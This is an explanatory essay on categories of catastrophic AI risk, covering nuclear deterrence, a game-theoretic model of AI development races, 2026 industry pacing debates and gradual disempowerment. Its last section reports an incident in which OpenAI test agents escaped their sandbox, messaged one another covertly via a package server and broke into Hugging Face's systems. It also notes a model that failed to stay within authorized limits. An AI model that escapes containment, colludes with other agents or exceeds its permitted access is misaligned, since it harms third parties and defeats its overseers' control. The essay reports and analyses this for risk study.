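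CSIS also modelled an American nuclear strike on China and found that none of its current missile silos would be likely to survive. China has six missile submarines and keeps one on patrol, but they are much noisier than American or Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. Even if China enlarged its mobile force and put it on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

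These results fit Bostrom's warning about smaller arsenals better than they fit a general claim that AI is undermining deterrence. CSIS attributes China's weakness mainly to the forces China has chosen, given the high accuracy of American weapons. It also thinks trying to exploit that weakness would be dangerous, because the United States would need to keep many warheads in reserve against Russia and 30 warheads could still devastate American cities.

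AI could also increase the danger without making a disarming strike possible, because governments act on what they believe. A government that overestimates its rival's ability to track its submarines may keep its missiles ready to launch at very short notice, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that it would then have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Trinkunas and Lin list other likely responses, including launching on warning and giving commanders in the field advance authority to fire. Both protect the ability to retaliate but make a mistake more likely to start a war.

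Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that the same technologies could help nuclear forces deceive an enemy and communicate more reliably. The balance between hiding nuclear forces and finding them could change if one country gained a large lead in AI. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that secure retaliation would limit the dominance such a lead could bring. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today but argues that a large enough lead could change this.

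That dissent deserves attention because reassuring forecasts for 20 years or more depend on the pace of engineering as well as on physics. Horowitz himself says the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect. Computing cannot remove the ocean's noise, but AI might make it much cheaper to build and deploy sensors in large numbers.

### Where the categories part

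Railway mobilization in 1914 and submarine tracking are both examples of structural risk, but only submarine tracking fits Type-2a, which requires powerful actors who can devastate civilization. The First World War killed perhaps 20 million people, about 1 per cent of the world's population, and no government in 1914 could have killed the 15 per cent that would count as devastation.

Some nuclear wars might also fall short of Type-2a. If a strike on a small arsenal succeeded almost completely, deaths could stay below Bostrom's threshold, unless smoke from burning cities cooled the climate and ruined harvests worldwide. The pressure to strike would be structural whether or not deaths reached the threshold.

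Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list monopoly, lost privacy and displaced labour as structural harms. These three can arise without weapons or a few dangerous actors. Bostrom's scheme would classify them only if the damage reached his threshold, and damage that did so through a great many small choices would be Type-2b.

The game also complicates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent. If one state hid its submarines better, its rival would have to be about 95 per cent sure of an attack, instead of 20 per cent, before striking first. The first state would then have less reason to fear a strike, and so less reason to strike first itself. A single careful government that can afford the submarines can therefore reduce this structural risk considerably.

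Agreements can also reduce the pressure to strike first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles so that each remained exposed to retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002. A similar limit on submarine tracking would be harder to write, because navies also use the tracking sensors to protect their own submarines.

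## The race between AI developers: accident, structural risk or Type-2a vulnerability

An AI developer, like a government that fears a first strike, may take a dangerous step because waiting looks worse. Bostrom raises this possibility in a note to his story about the atomic bomb's designers, who might have accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could create a real Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Launching would impose a risk externality, because the developer would gain much of the benefit of winning while the rest of the world bore most of the danger.

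If a misaligned system launched in such a race devastated civilization, the disaster would be Type-2a in Bostrom's scheme and an accident with structural causes in the triad. Classifying the disaster doesn't show whether competition would make developers take such risks. Bostrom cites a model he built with two colleagues on that question.

### How the model works

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

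A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

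Suppose two teams, with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and each extra win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005, which still leaves the cut worthwhile. Further cuts remain worthwhile for both teams until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

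The calculation changes if the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. A will win, but its lead limits how much care it can take. With an enmity of 1, A's safety level is 0.3, the size of the gap, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. At that level, B could overtake A only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain and gain B nothing.

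If enmity is 0.5, A can keep its safety level at 0.6 and still win. To overtake, B would have to go below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

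| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. So does a higher *μ*, because skimping on safety then makes less difference to who wins. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but reduces it when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. With *μ* at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk in such a race is about 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

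The model's most surprising result is that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity is high, it is usually more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. A strong team will cut its precautions if it sees a rival close behind, but if it can't see its rivals, it assumes it is probably well ahead. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to complete ignorance, because organizations knew their own resources but not how hard the task would be. Developers now publish test results with each new model, which probably puts them closer to the last column.

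### What the percentages depend on

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger. The model treats the race as a single contest in which only the first success counts, a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and nobody can stop or repair a dangerous system after launch. Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements, such as uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and a gradual move to the equilibrium instead of a jump.

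In the forum discussion *ai arms race*, a commenter objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This seems right for many ordinary failures, since few customers would pay for an agent that attacks computers it was told to leave alone. If the precautions that prevent such failures also improve the product, competition will encourage them. The model would then apply only to further precautions, such as months of extra testing for a danger that no customer has noticed. The same commenter suggested adding a government regulator.

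People outside the race do not appear in the model either. Someone who does not care which company wins has, in effect, an enmity of 0 and would choose complete safety. The two teams in the first example choose a safety level of 0.5 because they care who wins, and this difference in safety makes their race a risk externality.

The model supports Bostrom's view that such a race is a failure of coordination and not mere bad luck. When both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, each has a one in four chance of building a working AI, so its expected payoff is 0.25. Both would be better off keeping to complete safety, because each would still win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5.

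Each developer would still be tempted to break an agreement. If A keeps its safety level at 1, B does best by choosing about 0.82. B's payoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.54, A's falls to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 12 per cent.

A public promise by one team can therefore also be worth making without any agreement. A's payoff is 0.33, compared with 0.25 in an all-out race, because B no longer needs to cut its precautions so far to compete. The promise has this effect only if B believes it before choosing its own safety level. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask whether changing one agent makes the harm much less likely. It does with two teams, where the risk falls from 50 to 12 per cent. With five teams, the other four would keep racing, and the risk would fall only from 80 to about 75 per cent.

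### Calls for joint restraint in 2026

Anthropic once made a promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February, dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition closely resembles the model's rule that a leader takes as much care as its lead allows.

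In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for a joint slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

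Amodei wanted developers to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said that companies would find some useful forms of coordination legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass.

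Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to pace themselves and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would reduce misuse by customers, but its developer could still use it to build a stronger one.

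Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His remark closely matches the model's assumption that only first place matters. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

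Executives who ask for joint restraint are telling the public that slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage, which fits a Type-2a vulnerability. But they also have an interest in saying so, because the belief that no company can slow down alone excuses each one for carrying on.

### Developers that slowed down alone

OpenAI slowed down several times without a binding agreement. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in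 internal tests.

Anthropic followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out principles for legislation and described the company's voluntary measures. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. It was also transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

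These decisions disprove the strongest version of the race argument, that no developer can ever risk stopping before its rivals do. They are weaker evidence against the model, in which a leader can use its lead to take precautions. According to Mathur, Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but no more than a quarter of the lead over China.

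OpenAI's September pause is harder to reconcile with the model, in which two teams that know they are nearly equal take almost no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic were close competitors, yet OpenAI stopped training even though Anthropic did not have to do the same. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively.

One explanation is that the stakes were still far lower than in the model. A company that loses a few weeks on one release can compete again with the next, so no single release decides the race. The possible damage was also smaller. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be less than 1 per cent of annual world output, which is more than $100 trillion, and far below Bostrom's threshold of devastation.

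For this reason, it is too early to call the present race a Type-2a vulnerability. It would become one if the competitors' systems could devastate civilization and the companies were still under pressure to launch them. The companies' restraint in 2026 is weak evidence of what they would do then, when waiting might mean losing the race permanently.

### Liability, reputation and security

Companies may also have held back out of self-interest. Anthropic said its six-week delay was partly meant to protect its model weights, the trained parameters, from theft. It built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and by then it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A developer that cared only about winning would have good reason to do the same, because a rival with stolen weights could catch up at once, so delays for security are compatible with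 Type-2a incentives. The delay's other purpose, better alignment, does less to protect Anthropic's lead.

Reputation can also reward caution. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. But he admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

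Concern for reputation may lead developers to favour visible precautions over the most important ones. Alberto, who chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value, reports that some commentators read the September essay as marketing before Anthropic's planned public share sale. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic and xAI were both seeking large amounts of capital while their leaders called for a slower pace. This suggests that investors expect the companies to keep competing, though it does not show that the leaders' worry is insincere.

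Liability gives a developer a reason to avoid harm to identifiable victims, and it may have influenced OpenAI after its agents broke into another company's systems. It is much less effective against the largest dangers. Halving world output for a decade would cost more than $500 trillion. Even if courts still functioned, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most 0.2 per cent of that before going bankrupt, and the rest would remain an externality.

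In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because the incentives are misaligned.

Of these motives, security fits the race best, since it helps a company stay ahead. Liability and reputation give companies reasons to be cautious, which weakens the incentives behind a Type-2a vulnerability, but neither is likely to outweigh a prize as large as the one the model assumes. The people who run these companies may also not want to cause a disaster. The model accounts for this by giving the winner a payoff of zero if there is a disaster, and it still predicts a race when enmity is high.

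### Engineering, incentives and enforcement

If the disaster is treated as an accident, the first response is better engineering, and researchers can look for safety measures that slow development less. In the model, halving the speed a team loses by taking precautions is equivalent to doubling *μ*. For two teams with an enmity of 1, doubling *μ* from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 per cent to 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if they know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest favouring technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Engineering greatly reduces the risk in the model, but the remaining risk comes from teams that know how to be safer and choose not to be.

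From the structural perspective, the remedy is to change what developers gain by winning. Armstrong and colleagues propose building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. OpenAI now says it wants a market in which many companies can succeed, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If its competitors believed this, they would have less to fear from coming second, which corresponds to lower enmity. But OpenAI also values competition because it keeps power from concentrating in one organization. Merging the leading developers would slow the race but weaken that protection.

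If the race is a Type-2a vulnerability, developers also need an agreement they can enforce. In the two-team example, cheating on an agreement to be completely safe raises B's payoff by only 0.044, or 4.4 per cent of the value of a successful AI project. A penalty of 5 per cent of that value would therefore deter B from cheating if inspectors were certain to catch it. If they caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to be about 44 per cent.

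OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should do the enforcing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes an essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and Brockman want developers to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the limits would rest on an agreement between companies. The essay does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

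Amodei wants legislation. Mathur reports that under Amodei's framework, regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable AI model to develop its successor. Amodei's proposal is closer to what the model requires, because a developer could not leave the agreement whenever it lost its lead.

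Enforcing the thresholds depends on measurement. OpenAI proposes to define them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has promised to publish its own figures. Diario TI reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Because OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, outsiders cannot verify them.

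Published figures might also show rivals how close they are to each other, which makes the race worse in the model when enmity is high. But a developer can more safely keep its promises about precautions if an evaluator can confirm that a competitor is keeping its promises too. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says that neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

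Some critics think Amodei's framework is too weak even with enforcement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei opposes a pause or a ban because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build such systems first and that developers can build them safely. Neither kind of American law would bind Chinese developers. If China is six to 12 months behind, American companies could slow down by about that much before losing their lead, and a longer delay would need an agreement that China had reason to keep.

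## Gradual disempowerment: harm from many small choices

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future if enough organisations choose to give AI systems work that people used to do, even if no system attacked anyone or malfunctioned. An agreement between the leading AI developers would bind only a handful of companies, so shops, hospitals and tax offices could still make this choice using existing systems.

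*Gradual Disempowerment* starts by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is deliberate control, since people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The paper argues that the larger reason is that these systems have always needed human labour and thought to run. Kulveit summarises the argument in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Once human thinking stops being useful to these systems, he expects them to serve people less well.

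### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. About 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed in a century. Companies largely make what people want because people have wages to spend. But a company gains by replacing an employee with a cheaper AI system, and a company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose business to a faster rival. Employers must also meet minimum wage and safety rules for people but not for software. Workers then have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes them even easier to replace. As wages shrink, people have less influence over what the economy produces.

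Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas and customs used to need people to pass them on, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material, a harmful idea could spread without any human community surviving to pass it on. Individuals have good reasons to give AI this role, because it offers them cheap entertainment, personal tutoring and companions with unlimited patience.

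Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a short prompt could later elicit similar behaviour from other companies' models. The harm was slight, but the persona spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect, and automated police could stop protests before they grew. Governments would still have reasons to automate, such as keeping up with rival states and avoiding corrupt or disloyal officials. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests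 that established institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway still relies on human officials and police, so its example does not show whether those institutions would survive if AI replaced these workers too.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these three systems would correct one another, because influence passes between them for bad purposes as well as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. And since the incentive to replace people exists in all three systems, none is likely to stay unaffected and correct the others.

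### How small a gain is enough

Bostrom's closest category is Type-2b, in which a great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act and the combined damage devastates civilization. Ordinary motives are enough to cause the harm, as in Type-2a, where a few powerful actors hold the capability. He points out that cars would not warm the planet much if only a small fraction of the people able to drive did so. In his "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases could build up with little visible effect before temperatures shoot up. Gradual disempowerment could be similarly hard to notice, because the economy might grow quickly while people lost control of it.

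Bostrom gives the example of an act that saves each person a fraction *X* of their income but devastates civilization if half the population does it. He suspects that an *X* below 1 per cent would be enough to lead half the population to do it. He bases this on how little most people give to global charity, but admits that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

AI could easily save a company more than 1 per cent of its costs. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of a company's costs. If AI does one thirtieth of the work at half the price, the company saves 1 per cent of its costs. If its profit margin is 10 per cent, its profit rises by 9 per cent. If AI does half the work at half the price, the company saves 15 per cent of its costs, and its profit more than doubles until competitors do the same and prices fall.

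Bostrom's *X* is fixed, whereas the pressure to use AI grows as others use it. Pressure also grows in "runaway mob", another of his Type-2b scenarios, in which a mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, and so becomes harder to refuse as it gets larger.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the gain people would require to do the damaging act is spread evenly from almost nothing to 4 per cent of their income. If the gain is fixed at 1 per cent, a quarter of them do it, and civilization survives. Now suppose the gain rises from 1 per cent when nobody has done the act to 3.5 per cent when everyone has. Once the first quarter have done it, the gain is about 1.6 per cent, which is enough for 41 per cent of people. As more people do it, the gain keeps rising, until two-thirds have done it.

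The same feedback makes early restraint more valuable. If the gain from giving in were fixed, doubling everyone's reluctance would halve the share who give in. With the feedback, it would cut the share from 67 to 18 per cent, because each person who refuses also reduces the pressure on everyone else.

### Does it fit Type-2b?

Most of the actors are individually insignificant, as the definition requires. One family that uses an AI tutor or one firm that automates its accounts makes no difference to humanity's future. But a large state that automates its army and police is significant on its own, and so is a company that supplies AI to millions of others.

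Bostrom considers an extreme case of this in a note. If robots could replace workers and an AI police force could suppress any revolt, rulers might be able to kill much of their own population without ruining the economy or losing power. He classes this case as Type-2a. He adds that rulers would have less reason to do it, because the police would keep them in power anyway and a small part of the new wealth could give every citizen a high standard of living.

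Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, but it is less clear that each use of AI does some harm. The first company to automate its accounts may harm only its accountants, and its customers benefit from lower prices. Human influence may decline only once most companies have done the same. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that usefully assists people from AI that displaces their influence. Regulators can measure emissions, but they do not yet have a comparable measure of this displacement.

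The outcome of gradual disempowerment is the hardest part to fit into Bostrom's classification. Bostrom measures devastation by deaths (15 per cent of humanity) or lost output (over half of world GDP for more than ten years). Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose their share of influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

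Suppose world output grows tenfold and people's share of it falls from 100 to 20 per cent. They would be twice as rich as before but would control only a fifth of the economy. If their share fell to 4 per cent, their income would be 60 per cent lower than before, despite the same tenfold growth in GDP.

A rich but powerless humanity therefore does not meet the threshold's figures for deaths or GDP. He also counts any event that is just as bad, so one could argue that permanent powerlessness qualifies, but that depends on a value judgement. Absolute disempowerment could meet the threshold through deaths if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy and made food unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control and die out as a result. The argument does not depend on his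 personal estimate.

Bostrom's existential-risk version of the hypothesis fits relative disempowerment better. Besides the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, it covers "the permanent blighting of our future potential for realizing value". If humanity permanently lost the ability to choose its own direction, that might well count. Yet AI systems would arguably also be intelligent life that originated on Earth, and someone who thought the systems' activities valuable in themselves could deny that the potential had been lost, even if people no longer had any part in it.

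### What the number of actors adds to the triad

In the triad, gradual disempowerment is structural by default, because nobody needs to misuse a system and each system can do exactly what its owner asks. It also meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because if one firm refuses to replace its staff, a competitor will probably take its customers. But the risk from two nuclear powers that each fear a first strike would also be labeled structural. Type-2b separates the two cases by the number of actors and how much each one gains.

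The more a company gains by replacing people, the stronger a remedy has to be. If replacing people saves a company 1 per cent of its costs, a tax slightly above that would remove the incentive. If it saves 15 per cent, the tax would have to be 15 times as large, and evading it would be far more profitable. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence, such as taxes and compulsory human oversight, to be mostly stopgaps.

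The number of actors involved in a harm indicates who has to help prevent it. In Bostrom's example, governments that ruled just over half the world's population could prevent devastation by enforcing a ban, whatever everyone else did. The same approach would probably not work for AI, because countries that gave up AI's economic benefits would become weaker relative to those that did not. The most powerful economies might then be in the countries where people had the least influence.

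### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction based on how a catastrophe unfolds. In a decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

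Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, false material has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

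Unlike gradual disempowerment, this scenario needs a trigger and ends in collapse, so it could meet Bostrom's threshold much more easily. In the triad, the cyberattack is misuse, and the damage that follows has structural causes. The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk also does not depend on the number of actors. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the steady build-up of nuclear weapons, which a few states carried out.

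Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses the term "aggregative" for such risks in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Her model is a financial crisis. As banks reduced their cash reserves over decades, any bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few failures to alarm regulators until the whole system had become fragile. Vredenburgh thinks aggregative risks are less likely to produce the kind of serious AI accident that some people expect to frighten governments into action, because the system may absorb every shock until it is close to collapse. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks now use to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

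Caution may also fail because people judge each decision separately. Suppose a government forbids anything with at least a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each new use of AI adds an independent chance of 0.01 per cent. The government would approve every use, and after a thousand approvals the total chance would be about 9.5 per cent. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid a suitably large chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that the principle leaves open whether this applies to each decision or to all of them together.

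Kasirzadeh answers two objections to the accumulative view. The first is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's societies are far more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover from them, since most economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and makes monitoring more necessary. That is a reason to try, but unlike bank regulators, people monitoring these disruptions don't know which quantities to watch.

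### Can people keep their influence?

Much of the dispute over gradual disempowerment concerns the economy. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages but calls the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated. People without wages could still own shares in the companies that use AI, or live on taxes collected from those companies.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could still receive income from property or the state, but doubt that either would preserve their influence. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations. Income from the state is less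 secure than income from property, since a government that no longer needs its citizens' work could reduce it.

People also disagree about whether the danger depends on misaligned AI. The same post discusses a version in which AIs are partially misaligned but none seeks power. It considers this version distinct and worth some attention, but only possibly plausible. Kulveit and colleagues think that society could drift away from human interests even if every system followed its instructions. A shopkeeper's perfectly loyal AI adviser might still recommend replacing the staff. But loyal advisers could also warn people about the combined effect and help them negotiate with one another, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Obedient AI would make coordination easier, but it would not guarantee safety.

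A sceptic could rightly point out that people have never had much control. Even a large majority in a democracy cannot simply make a company switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company. But the argument is mainly about what happens when governments and companies no longer need voters, and less about what voters can command.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh both describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that could slow it. People act on what they believe is happening, as when customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Fear of AI could similarly produce protest movements, new laws and refusals to use it long before most people had lost their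 influence.

Jedlička's criticism is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they say much more about what would weaken it than about what might strengthen it. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, though they think intervention is still possible. In the invented example above, if people's reluctance grew as fast as the gain from the damaging act, the share who gave in would stay at a quarter instead of reaching two-thirds. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the reluctance or the gain would grow faster, and nobody has measured either.

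Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI to arrive. He does not claim that opposition would make the future safe, and he thinks earlier accounts underestimate the chance of major social conflict as AI spreads. Such a conflict could kill enough people to reach Bostrom's threshold even if people kept their influence over the economy and the state.

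## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises got out of their closed environment and broke into the AI repository Hugging Face. OpenAI had not asked them to do this, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

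### The test and the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off safeguards it applies to its public products in order to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server to install software packages.

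About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. On 8 July some began leaving messages for others on the package server, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They used previously unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed.

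On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. They reached 41 of the company's data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal services. Within 13 hours of controlling the first worker, they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's wider infrastructure. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

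Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Thomas Wolf, one of its founders, said its security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realized that this was not an ordinary human attack. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that safety restrictions on closed models then stopped the team from using them to analyse the attack, so it turned to an open model. Other defenders have had the same difficulty with restricted cyber models.

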